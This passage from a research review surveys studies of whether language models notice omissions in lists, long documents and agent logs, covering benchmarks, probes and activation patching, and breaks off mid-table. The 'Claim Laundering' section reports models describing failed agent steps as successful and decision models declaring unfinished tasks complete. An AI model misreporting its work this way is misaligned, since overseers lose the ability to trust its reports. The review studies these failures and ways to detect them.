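However, the experimenters supplied the words "Volvo Buses" themselves, ran them through the model, and probed the resulting hidden state. That state need not exist while the model is writing "BMW". Similarly, a probe might score the clause from the standard terms as correct once someone pasted it in. That would show that the model can recognise the clause, but not that any hidden state indicated it was missing when the list ended at nine.

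### Why listing is harder than judging

The tests of single facts don't show whether models omit items from lists because they don't know them. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with lists as answers, attributes omissions to missing knowledge. The best of its 34 models scored below 37% without reasoning, and supplying the relevant source text added 34 to 65 points. But a source text would also help a model that had stored the facts and could not recall them, so the gain doesn't show that the knowledge was missing.

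Models also leave out answers that are in front of them. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions with several correct options, such as questions about a gene's synonyms. The models' precision (the share of their chosen options that were correct) was almost always higher than their coverage (the share of correct options that they chose). The study attributes this to models choosing only the options they are more confident about. If so, some omissions come from caution rather than a lack of knowledge. But the same imbalance would appear if the models knew only some of the answers.

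*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by taking memory out of the task. Models were given 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and had either to list every word that met the rule or to answer yes or no for each word separately. The researchers scored both tasks with F1, which combines precision and coverage and reaches 1 only when both are perfect.

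Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 when listing and 0.93 when judging, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 and 0.96. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's listing score rose to 0.98, level with its judging score, plausibly because reasoning lets the model check the words one at a time before it writes the list.

Stopping too soon explains only part of the difference. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B fill in a checkbox for every word, so that it no longer had to decide when to stop, its score rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still below its score of 0.76 for judging.

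A list can also be about the right length and still leave out correct items. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B listed 5.5 words on average, close to the correct average of 4.9, but its F1 was only 0.42 because it listed wrong words in place of right ones. The diary experiment guarded against this by checking the content of every entry instead of only counting entries.

### How a model picks the next item and stops

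An omitted item might still be active inside the model when the list ends. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) looked for such activity while Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B named three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They converted the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP directly into scores for words, to see which words each component made more or less likely.

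From the middle layers on, the MLPs raised the scores of all three answers at every step, whether or not the model had already written them. In later layers, attention and the MLPs lowered the scores of the answers already written, so a new one scored highest.

The same process could raise the score of a clause that the model never lists, at the point where the model stops. Yan and Jia's experiment can't show whether this happens, because every prompt asked for exactly three answers and they analysed only responses in which all three were correct. Even if it does happen, the raised score would not be a signal of incompleteness, because a request for three Chinese cities may well raise the score of a fourth, which a complete answer leaves out.

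The closest study of how a model decides to stop used a model that reads images. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked it to give, for example, the letter inside every heart. They used activation patching to study how the model tracks its place in the strip.

In one test, they copied the hidden state at a comma from a run where the model had just listed the letters in panels 2 and 4 into a run where it had written nothing and the hearts were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. With the state copied at layer 20, the model started at panel 6 in 98.4% of cases, as if it had finished everything up to panel 4. It would have started at panel 3 if the state meant "two letters written", or at panel 1 if it meant "panels 2 and 4 are done".

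From that position, the model moves to the nearest matching panel it has not yet written, usually to the right, and stops if there is none. It sometimes goes back for a panel it skipped. When the experimenters wrote only the third heart's letter for it, the model continued with the fourth in 64.4% of lists and returned to the second in 34.4%. The diary models never went back, but they were working from memory and were told to keep the entries in order.

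After each letter, the model writes either a comma or the token that ends its turn. Gandikota and colleagues found that a group of attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer, controls this choice. Copying those heads' outputs between runs made every finished list continue and 96.8% of unfinished lists stop. Copying the outputs of the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

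These heads carry something close to an incompleteness signal, and the model uses it. They keep the list going while a requested item remains, and the model acts on their outputs even when those outputs have been copied in and are wrong. But if a model produced the tenant's list this way, it would have stopped at nine because the heads no longer signaled a remaining item. Only some other state could then have registered the gap.

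The experiment did not examine lists that end too soon. The panels were few and always in view, and to test how the model keeps its place, the researchers kept only runs in which it would have given the right next letter. Whether models list text or remembered facts in the same way is still unknown.

A model may also encode an expected answer length before it writes anything. Merzouk and colleagues used a probe at the last token of the prompt to partly predict the length of the answer. On ordinary-language tasks, the probe's error was 57–88% of the error from always guessing the median length. A model might therefore end a list because it has reached a typical length, even if items remain.

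In Qwen3-4B's answers to maths problems, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait". This increase may reflect extra work to come, or the probe may simply be responding to the word.

### Whether models notice a gap in a finished list

Chen and colleagues also asked models to correct ready-made lists. They took 240 sets of synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and either left each set unchanged, added two wrong words, or removed two correct ones. The table shows the results for three Qwen2.5 models alongside their scores on judging and listing synonyms.

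| Qwen2.5 model | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 when judging whether a word belongs | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Coverage when listing the synonyms | 36% | 45% | 58% |
| Added wrong words found | 71% | 86% | 86% |
| Removed words restored | 10% | 15% | 38% |
| Words added to a complete list, on average | 1.1 | 1.2 | 5.5 |

A model can check a wrong word that is already in a list, but it has to supply a missing word itself. The largest model restored more of the missing words but also added far more words to lists that were already complete.

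GPT-5.1 behaved similarly on the lists built from a rule, even though all 15 candidate words were in view. It found 64% of the planted omissions but added words to 54% of the complete lists, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The test gave a model credit only for naming a removed word, so a model that registered a gap but guessed the wrong word would have failed. WordNet also lacks some synonyms, so some of the additions counted as errors were probably right. Asking the model only whether the list is complete would be a fairer test.

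Even with those allowances, the 7-billion-parameter model judged fairly well which words belonged but restored only one in ten of the removed words. A model can store a fact and recognise it when shown it without registering that its list omits it.

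## Tests of what models miss in long documents

The clause in the lease's schedule is in the prompt in full, unlike the clause in the standard terms, so if the model leaves it out, the reason cannot be that the model never learned it. Researchers study such failures by moving a needed passage around a long text to see where models miss it, or by deleting passages to see whether models detect the gaps.

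### The lost-in-the-middle effect

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer. The others were the closest matches a search system could find that did not contain it. The 2,655 questions came from real Google searches. The researchers changed the order of the passages and counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

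Accuracy was usually highest when the relevant passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it had only the relevant passage and 56.1% when it had no passages and had to answer from memory. With 20 or 30 passages and the relevant one in the worst position, it scored lower than it did from memory.

A second task tested little besides search. The prompt contained 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the identifier paired with a given key. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, but one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% in its worst condition. That version scored 100% on 300 pairs when the researchers put the request before the pairs as well as after them. These models process each token using only earlier tokens, so when the request comes last, they process every pair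 before they reach the key. But repeating the question made little difference with the Wikipedia passages.

The schedule is near the end of the lease, where these models did well. Position would better explain a clause missing from the middle.

### Proposed causes

One explanation lies in how the models are built. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, calculate how much each input token can influence the final position, where the model chooses its next token. They describe each layer as a mixture:

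R = (1 − λ) I + λ A

Here A contains the attention weights, λ is the share of information that comes from attention, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves each token's information where it is. Multiplying the matrices for all layers gives each token's total influence.

Three features of a language model together often leave the middle of a text with the least influence. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every additional layer shifts influence towards the start of the text. The running sum that carries each token's state from layer to layer keeps information at that token's position, which favours recent tokens. Position encoding, which represents word order, often favours nearby tokens too.

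The researchers compared their theory's predictions with the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between the two was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for an earlier theory that included only attention. But their theory leaves out the MLPs and the effects of training. Also, a token with little influence on average may still be decisive for a particular question.

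Training also matters. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) concludes from a separate mathematical model that neither backward-looking attention nor the running sum forces a U shape by itself. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the effect to training that rarely teaches models that any position may hold crucial information. In that paper, further training Mistral 7B on questions about short segments within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens greatly reduced the loss in the middle. Hsieh and colleagues also improved models' use of the middle by subtracting the attention that a position attracts regardless of its content, according to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026).

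### How much position matters in 2026

Models do not always show the U shape. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, found that models given up to 128,000 tokens generally did best with facts near the end of the input. In long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start.

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into text from Balzac's novels and asked 30 questions about them. They varied the length of the text and how far into it the facts appeared. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 retrieved explicitly stated facts almost perfectly wherever they appeared, and Gemini did so in texts of up to a million tokens. Claude 4.5 Haiku still did worse on facts in the middle than on those near the start or end, and its accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle. ChatGPT-5-mini's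 accuracy dropped to about 80% when the facts were halfway through.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also tested an instruction to admit not knowing if the text did not contain the answer. At full length, this lowered ChatGPT-5-mini's retrieval of stated facts from 89% to 72%, because the model declined to answer questions that the text answered. Such a refusal concerns whether the document contains the answer, not whether the model's own answer is complete, and here it was wrong.

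Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, varied the position of the task itself, placing a school maths problem either at the end of a long prompt or in the middle, surrounded by filler. At 64,000 tokens, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by this model and four newer ones, with 50 problems per condition.

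| Model | Among solved problems, 64K tokens: end | Middle | Among unanswered problems, 8K tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 22 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 |

The effect of position depended on the filler. Three of the four newer models showed almost no effect when the filler was solved problems, but all four did worse in the middle when the filler problems had no answers. At 64,000 tokens, with news and encyclopedia text as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash did slightly better in the middle than at the end.

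Among the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of wrong answers to problems in the middle of the document matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% at the end. This suggests that the models often solved the wrong problem. The researchers acknowledge that their results may reflect interference from similar text rather than the problem's position.

The 8% figure therefore does not predict how often a model would miss a clause in the middle of a lease. The tenant's request would normally come at the start or end of the prompt, and only the clauses would be in the middle. The interference is more relevant, since a lease contains many similar provisions.

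### What Lu and colleagues decoded

A model that misses an item in its prompt may have failed to find it, or may have found it but failed to use it. Lu and colleagues used probes to distinguish these cases. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a Gemma model on both of Liu and colleagues' tasks, with 100 pairs of identifiers or 30 passages in each prompt.

For each prompt, the researchers saved the hidden state of the last token at every layer. They then trained a separate linear probe for each layer to predict which of the 100 pairs, or which of the 30 passages, contained the answer. The training and test prompts shared no pairs or passages.

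Wherever the needed item was placed, the best layer's probe identified its position more often than the model answered correctly. With the identifiers, some layer's probe was almost always right, even when the model gave a wrong answer or suggested that the prompt didn't contain the key. Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell".

With the identifiers, the probes' accuracy at reading the location rose through the early layers and became perfect at layer 13. Items in the middle took more layers than others. With the passages, accuracy for items in the middle peaked and then fell in later layers.

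In a further experiment with 35 to 50 passages, answer accuracy was lower for positions where probe accuracy peaked at a later layer. A model that locates an item late may have too few layers left to use it. But this is a correlation, and something else that makes a position difficult could cause both the delay and the wrong answers.

Probe accuracy and answer accuracy also differ partly because the probe's task is easier. The probe picks one of 100 positions, while the model must copy a 36-character identifier without a mistake. A model could find the right pair but make an error copying the identifier, or find the right passage but misread it.

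The probes decoded the location of the needed item. They read hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so there was no omission yet to register. The training labels also did not depend on whether the model went on to answer correctly. If pair 50 contained the answer, an accurate probe would output "50" whether the model then answered correctly, answered wrongly or refused.

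Lu and colleagues distinguish between locating an item and being able to cite it, and both differ from registering that a finished answer lacks the item.

### AbsenceBench

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find what is missing from a text. They gave the model an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked it to list exactly the missing lines. The 4,302 cases consist of poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub, and average about 5,000 tokens, counting both versions.

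The researchers scored the answers with F1 rather than coverage alone, because a model could include every missing line by copying out the whole original. They tested 14 models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
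| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Gemini had the best average score, 71.2%, on a task that a simple program could solve by comparing the two versions line by line. The two models tested with and without reasoning did 7.9% better on average with it, but used about 8,000 extra tokens per case. Gemini's reasoning was on average 5.7 times as long as the original document. Fu and colleagues suspect that some models were writing the document out again to find the gaps.

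Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a higher deletion rate removes more consecutive lines, which a model can recite in one stretch, while isolated gaps make it stop and start again. If so, three missing clauses scattered through the lease would be harder to list than three consecutive ones.

To compare omissions with additions, the researchers inserted lines from the Harry Potter books into poems and code changes and asked three models to find them. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores on omissions were 56.9% lower on average.

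That comparison probably overstates the difference. A sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a poem or code, so a model can find it without checking the original. A fairer test would insert another line by the same poet, which a model could identify only by comparing the two versions.

### Why gaps might be hard to see

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from how attention works. For each token, attention computes a query and compares it with the key of each earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more information attention brings in from that token. A deleted line has no tokens and therefore no keys, so attention has nothing to match at the gap.

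The researchers tested this by marking each gap with either the label "missing line" or a row of underlines. Scores for three models rose by 35.7% on average across the two kinds of marker, and by 41.9% with the label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3% with the label.

The markers gave attention something to match, as the hypothesis requires. But they also revealed how many gaps there were and where, so the models no longer had to search for them. Any theory in which finding the gaps is the hard part would predict the same improvement.

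The missing line still has attention keys because it appears in the original version. To find it, the model must notice that it has no counterpart in the second version. Attention is poorly suited to signaling that a line has no counterpart, because its weights always add up to one and so go to other tokens instead, perhaps those of a similar line.

If this is right, a model that checks its answer by rereading the nine clauses it listed will have no text to attend to for the clauses it left out. It would have to go through the termination clauses in the lease and look for each one in the answer. In the panel experiment described earlier, attention heads did something similar, continuing a list while a matching panel remained. So the model can use attention to compare a short list with its source, at least when the source is a short strip of shapes and letters.

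Newer scores are also evidence against a strict limit on models' ability to detect missing content. The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists only the original models, but *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing benchmarks, includes a rerun with Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6% on poems, 100% on number sequences and 44.7% on code changes when tested on 3,278 of the cases with the original prompts. With a more general prompt, its scores on poems and number sequences were the same, but its score on code changes fell to 23.4%.

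Even on code, the model found 99.9% of the deleted lines with the original prompts, but it listed about 13 lines per case when fewer than four were missing. The low score therefore reflects poor discrimination between deleted and remaining lines rather than a failure to detect deletions.

In the first run, the model often failed to follow the instructions on long prompts, and its combined score across all three kinds of text was 71.3%. The researchers then divided the work into smaller chunks and repeated any that failed checks on the number and order of answers, which raised the combined score to 96.1%. The result shows that a model can find omitted lines very reliably with these precautions, but it doesn't show that a model will do so whenever asked.

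The list-correction test by Chen and colleagues suggests a different explanation: a reviewer has to think of a missing item before checking for it. Lack of understanding does not explain the models' failures, because when asked to write the rule for a word list as a short program, they produced programs that classified the words almost perfectly (F1 about 0.99).

The need to supply the missing item explains failures on AbsenceBench less well, because the original version contains every line that could be missing. The difficulty there is checking the lines one by one, which the lease also requires.

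### Checking an answer against its source

The tenant's problem is harder than AbsenceBench in one respect, because the answer is not a copy of the lease with lines removed, so a model cannot match the two line by line. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a more similar task in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, in which a model checks a doctor's note against the transcript of the consultation.

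The main test used 495 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete. The other had a fact removed (293 pairs) or a fact added or changed (202 pairs). A judge model read the transcript and scored each note separately. The researchers calculated how often the flawed note scored below the complete one, counting ties as half, so that guessing gives 0.5.

Across eight versions of the judge, results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Four of the eight versions included an explicit question about completeness. A model from the Gemini family showed the same imbalance on two of the versions.

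Some of the omissions were debatable because, in 57 pairs, the note still stated the removed fact in full under another heading. The best judge scored 0.53 on these pairs, close to guessing, and 0.69 when the fact was completely gone. The judges could therefore detect omissions to some extent, but much less well than false additions.

Fox and colleagues then had models list the facts in the transcript and check whether each one appeared in the note, rather than asking them whether anything was missing. On a held-out part of the data, this scored 0.79 for omissions, while the best ordinary judge scored between 0.53 and 0.65 in three runs on the same notes. A single prompt with the same two steps flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete ones, which was an improvement but still missed most of the incomplete notes.

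The prompt worked only when the model's reasoning was switched on. Its score on the held-out notes was 0.67 with reasoning and 0.55 without. The eight ordinary judges also ran with reasoning off, so their results describe quick checks and may underestimate what a model can do with more time.

The tenant could use the same two steps, asking the model to go through the lease provision by provision and check whether each termination clause is in the list. Finding the three missing clauses this way, like recounting the clauses, would not show that the model had registered that the list was incomplete when it stopped.

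### A located item and an unregistered gap

Lu and colleagues found that models' hidden states contained the location of items the models failed to use. In the deletion experiments, models often failed to identify what was missing from a text even when they had the full source. Together, these results suggest that a model could represent where the schedule's clause is without representing that its answer omits that clause. Representing the location requires only the lease and the request, but representing the omission also requires comparing them with the answer.

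That is still an inference, because no single experiment tested both. The studies used different models, and Fu and colleagues examined only what the models wrote. A model that could not name a missing line might still have had a hidden state marking the text as incomplete. AbsenceBench's scoring would not have revealed this, since a model earned credit only for producing the exact line.

Fox and colleagues' judges only had to give the incomplete note a lower score, without naming what was missing, and they still did little better than guessing. This is stronger evidence that models lack a signal they can readily report, at least when they answer without reasoning.

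All of these models, however, were checking texts that someone else had prepared. A model writing its own list processes the lease and the request as it writes, and it may keep track of its place, as the panel experiment showed. It could therefore register a gap in its own answer that it would miss in someone else's, or the reverse.

A version of the identifier task could test both parts of the inference. The prompt would contain 100 pairs and ask for the values of twelve keys, and the researchers would keep the runs in which the model stopped early. Just before the stop token, they would use one probe to identify the pairs the model left out and another to distinguish incomplete lists from complete ones. As in the lease test proposed earlier, the number of requested items would have to vary. If the first probe succeeded and the second did no better than guessing, the hidden state would contain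 the missing items but no readable sign that the answer lacked them.

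## What hidden states reveal, and whether the model uses it

Existing probes do not detect incomplete answers, but some detect related properties. Most of these predict whether an answer will be correct. Others detect whether a step in a task has worked, which is closer to incompleteness because an agent that stops after a failed step leaves work undone. In both cases, showing that a probe succeeds is easier than showing what information it relies on or whether the model uses that information.

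### Predicting correctness before the answer

A probe can predict whether a model will answer a question correctly before the model has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. The probe's direction is the difference between two averages:

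w = μ_true − μ_false

Here μ_true is the average hidden state for questions the model went on to answer correctly, and μ_false is the average for the rest. A question's score is how far its hidden state lies along w.

The researchers found this direction using trivia questions and then applied it unchanged to other subjects. They compared it with the models' stated confidence and with classifiers that saw only the wording of the question. On the trivia questions, one of the wording classifiers did slightly better than the probe. On new subjects, the probe's AUROC exceeded the best alternative's by 0.10–0.22 for the birth years of notable people, 0.05–0.18 for the countries of cities, and 0.28–0.39 for simple arithmetic. Some models occasionally answered "I don't know" without being told they could, and tended to do so on questions with low scores.

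*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) measured hidden states slightly later, after the model had begun to reason. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. It solved logic puzzles by deciding whether a statement was true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin kept only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

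The probe had an AUROC of 0.758 for predicting whether the final answer would be correct. The probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote scored only 0.515, and a simple classifier based on the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 0.641. The test covered 412 answers, 45 of which were wrong.

It is hard to be sure that a model has not yet given its answer. Earlier versions of Kirin's study cut each text just before the line labelled as the final answer. A later audit of one set of puzzles found that 56% of the texts had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. A probe on those texts might have been checking a stated answer rather than predicting one.

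### What else a probe could be reading

The information a probe finds may also be readable from the text. Kirin fine-tuned a stronger text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, on the same 48 tokens, and the classifier scored 0.770, level with the probe. But this comparison depends on how responses are graded. When Kirin graded each response by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777.

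A model computes its hidden states from the text, so a good enough reader of that text could in principle always match a probe's accuracy. A match shows only that an observer can get the information without examining the hidden states, not that the hidden states lack it.

Surface features of an answer can sometimes predict its correctness better than the model's hidden states. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the conclusions of logical arguments. Under strict marking, ten surface features, such as length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. The wrong answers were often visibly fragments. The tenant's nine clauses do not look like a fragment, so surface features would probably help less there, but an experiment on omissions would still have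 to measure them.

The probe may instead be recognising hard questions. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. If a predictor gives every run of the easier task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the harder one 0.9, its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90, even though it uses no information from the runs themselves. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because every run gets the same score.

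A predictor of this kind scored 0.945 overall but 0.500 within tasks on 80,036 runs of a coding agent. The researchers then trained probes on the hidden states of two open models that had attempted 500 programming tasks ten times each. The probes, read after one to ten turns, averaged 0.509 and 0.513 within tasks for the two models. For one of the models, there was enough data to rule out a within-task score above about 0.55.

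These readings were taken long before the agents finished. Predictions from the agents' visible behaviour improved later in the run, reaching 0.656 within tasks on complete runs. A probe for omissions would read the end of an answer, where more of the evidence is available, so it could still work despite the weak early results.

Puzzle difficulty posed a similar problem for Kirin's probe. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, the hidden states scored 0.683, while token probabilities and simple facts about the puzzle, such as the length of its proof, scored 0.681. Combining the hidden states with these gave 0.734, an increase that could be due to chance.

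Puzzle difficulty cannot fully explain the probe's results, because the probe also distinguished right from wrong answers to the same puzzle. In 73 such pairs, it scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 75% for the simple text classifier.

These pairs suggest another explanation, that the probe may have been detecting that the model was about to answer too quickly. Across a larger group of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually reached its conclusion sooner. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of the pairs where this happened and in 52% of the others.

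That explanation would be a serious problem for an omission probe, because incomplete lists also tend to end early. The probe could succeed by detecting that the model is about to stop, which Merzouk and colleagues showed is partly readable from hidden states. On one set of maths problems, though, the wording and length of the prompt accounted for about half of their length probe's advantage over guessing the median length.

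Correctness probes also transfer poorly between skills. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used trivia questions to find a direction that failed on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and using more trivia questions did not help. Kirin trained a new probe for GSM8K, but when it compared answers to the same problem, it picked the right one only 53% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance given the uncertainty. A probe that detects missing clauses might fail to detect missing test cases or missing symptoms.

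### A verdict lost at the final readout

Information that doesn't show in a model's answer may still have come close to changing it. Villuri and colleagues showed the 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from a set of premises. Half did, and the researchers had made the other half invalid with a single change, such as adding a negation. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right half the time. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for forms of argument that weren't in the probe's training data.

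The researchers then looked at the model's own output scores. When a model must choose between two tokens, its choice depends on one number, the margin:

m = u · h

Here h is the final hidden state and u is the difference between the output weights for "YES" and "NO". The model answers "YES" if the margin m is above zero. It was above zero in all 1,200 cases, but was usually higher for valid conclusions. Without any training, m detected valid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887.

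Most of the verdict had therefore reached the output, but the model did not express it because its threshold was in the wrong place. Raising the threshold from zero to about 2.9, a value fitted on other arguments, increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the margin scored 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the probe added little.

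The probe's score also needs some discounting, because part of what the probe detected was how plausible the conclusion sounded. A probe on hidden states computed from the conclusion without the premises still scored 0.817.

The method found little signal in a second task, in which the model had to determine whether an ant would end at a given position after four to six moves on a grid. The margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which suggests that the model had hardly computed the position.

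In the lease example, the equivalent measurement is the probability the model gives "yes" when the tenant asks whether the list is complete. If the model always says yes but gives "yes" a lower probability after incomplete lists, the information is in its output probabilities, and using it requires only a better threshold. Fox and colleagues found a similar pattern when checking doctors' notes for omissions. One method compared each note with about 62 facts from the consultation, far more than any real note contains, and flagged 98.7% of complete notes as faulty. Yet its coverage score ranked the complete note above the incomplete one in about 82% of pairs.

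### Failed steps that the log records as successes

*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of unfinished work. It studies decision models, which choose an agent's next action from a fixed set of options in a single pass instead of writing text. The model sees the goal, a log of what the agent has done, and the current state of the app or website.

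An agent's log can be inconsistent with the current state. In one of the study's examples, an agent has to turn on Wi-Fi. The log records that the agent tapped the switch and completed the task, but the screen shows that Wi-Fi is still off. The decision model assigns a 65% probability to declaring the task finished. The same conflict could occur in the lease example if an agent logged that it had read the amendment when the file had failed to open.

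To find out what drives these decisions, the researchers built five versions of each situation:

| Version | Action in the log | Claim of success in the log | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Yes | No | Changed as intended |
| Done, with claim | Yes | Yes | Changed as intended |
| Not attempted | No | No | Unchanged |
| Failed | Yes | No | Unchanged |
| Failed, with claim | Yes | Yes, but false | Unchanged |

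With 1,235 situations, this gave 6,175 states. The phone states used text descriptions of real screens from 245 Android apps. The others came from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In each case, the model could act as if the step had worked by declaring the task complete, moving on to the next step or buying the product.

The "Done" and "Failed" versions have the same log but different screens, so comparing them isolates the effect of the screen. For one model, decider-4b, a screen that showed success raised the probability of declaring a phone task complete by about 5% in relative terms. Adding the action to the log roughly tripled the probability, and adding the claim of success more than doubled it again.

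The researchers tested four models in all three settings, and in every combination some part of the log had a larger average effect than the current state. After failed steps with a false claim, the models committed in 53–100% of cases. Kev-9B, a larger model tested only on phones, was affected more by the screen than by either part of the log, but it still declared 65% of these failed tasks complete.

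The researchers had written the false claims, but language models also produce them. The team asked Qwen3.5-9B to summarise 200 failed phone steps, showing it the screen before and after each one. It wrongly described 39% of them as successful. Three decision models then declared the task complete 77–94% of the time after a false summary, compared with 26–48% after an accurate one.

### What the probes found

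Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the last step had worked, then tested them on apps, tasks and shopping goals absent from the training data. The table compares the probes with the model's own probability of committing and with a classifier given only text. The figures are AUROCs for the three models whose hidden states the researchers could read in every setting.

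| Setting | Model's own output | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.63–0.69 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.59 |
| ALFWorld | 0.72–0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.55–0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because any classifier can learn the cues these environments provide. ALFWorld prints "Nothing happens." after a failed action, and WebShop shows the required options as unselected. The scores still show that the models often failed to act on evidence that was easy to find.

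The phone results matter more because nothing on the screen shows the failure. On the phone tasks, the probes did better than both the text classifier and the models' own outputs. When the researchers used only states whose logs reported success, so that the logs could not help distinguish failure from success, the probes still scored 0.74–0.79, while the models' outputs scored 0.51–0.61.

However, the text classifier was a weak baseline. It used counts of words and word pairs on the screen, without the goal. The goal matters because a screen with Wi-Fi off is a success only if the goal was to turn it off. Kirin's results show how much a stronger text baseline can change the comparison, and a fair baseline here would use the goal, the log and the screen together.

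On phones, the final action completes the task, so "the last step worked" and "the task is finished" always have the same label, and the probe could be detecting either. An experimenter could separate them by adding cases in which the last step worked but the agent had skipped an earlier one, for example by opening every file except the amendment.

### Where the log takes over

The researchers used activation patching to find when each input begins to influence decider-4b's decision. They patched one layer at a time between two versions of a situation, at the position where the model makes its choice, and measured how much of the difference between the two decisions each patch reproduced.

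At layer 24 of 32, copying the hidden state reproduced 60% of the screen's effect on phones and 72% of the equivalent effect in ALFWorld. It reproduced 25% of the effect of the claim of success on phones and 21% in ALFWorld. By layer 30, the figures for the claim had risen to 62% and 46%. In a larger model, decider-12b, the current state also took effect before the log.

This suggests that evidence of the failure reaches the decision point first and that the log's influence then outweighs it in the last layers, but it does not show that the log erases the evidence. Deleting the log's tokens from layer 20 onwards did not change the decisions, probably because the log's content had already spread to other tokens.

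Patching also shows that the screen has some effect on the decision. On phones, though, the average effect was tiny, and the researchers patched only pairs in which the decision changed by at least a set amount. They also copied the entire hidden state, not just the component the probe reads, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the signal the probe found or other information about the screen.

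### A veto built on the signal

Software around a model can use a signal even if the model itself makes little use of it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built a veto called EviGate, which checks the probe whenever the model chooses to stop, proceed or buy. If the probe's estimated probability that the last step worked is too low, the agent takes the best alternative action.

They tested the veto in working agents, making actions fail silently, usually 30–40% of the time. The phone agent ran in a text simulator. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

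| Condition | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
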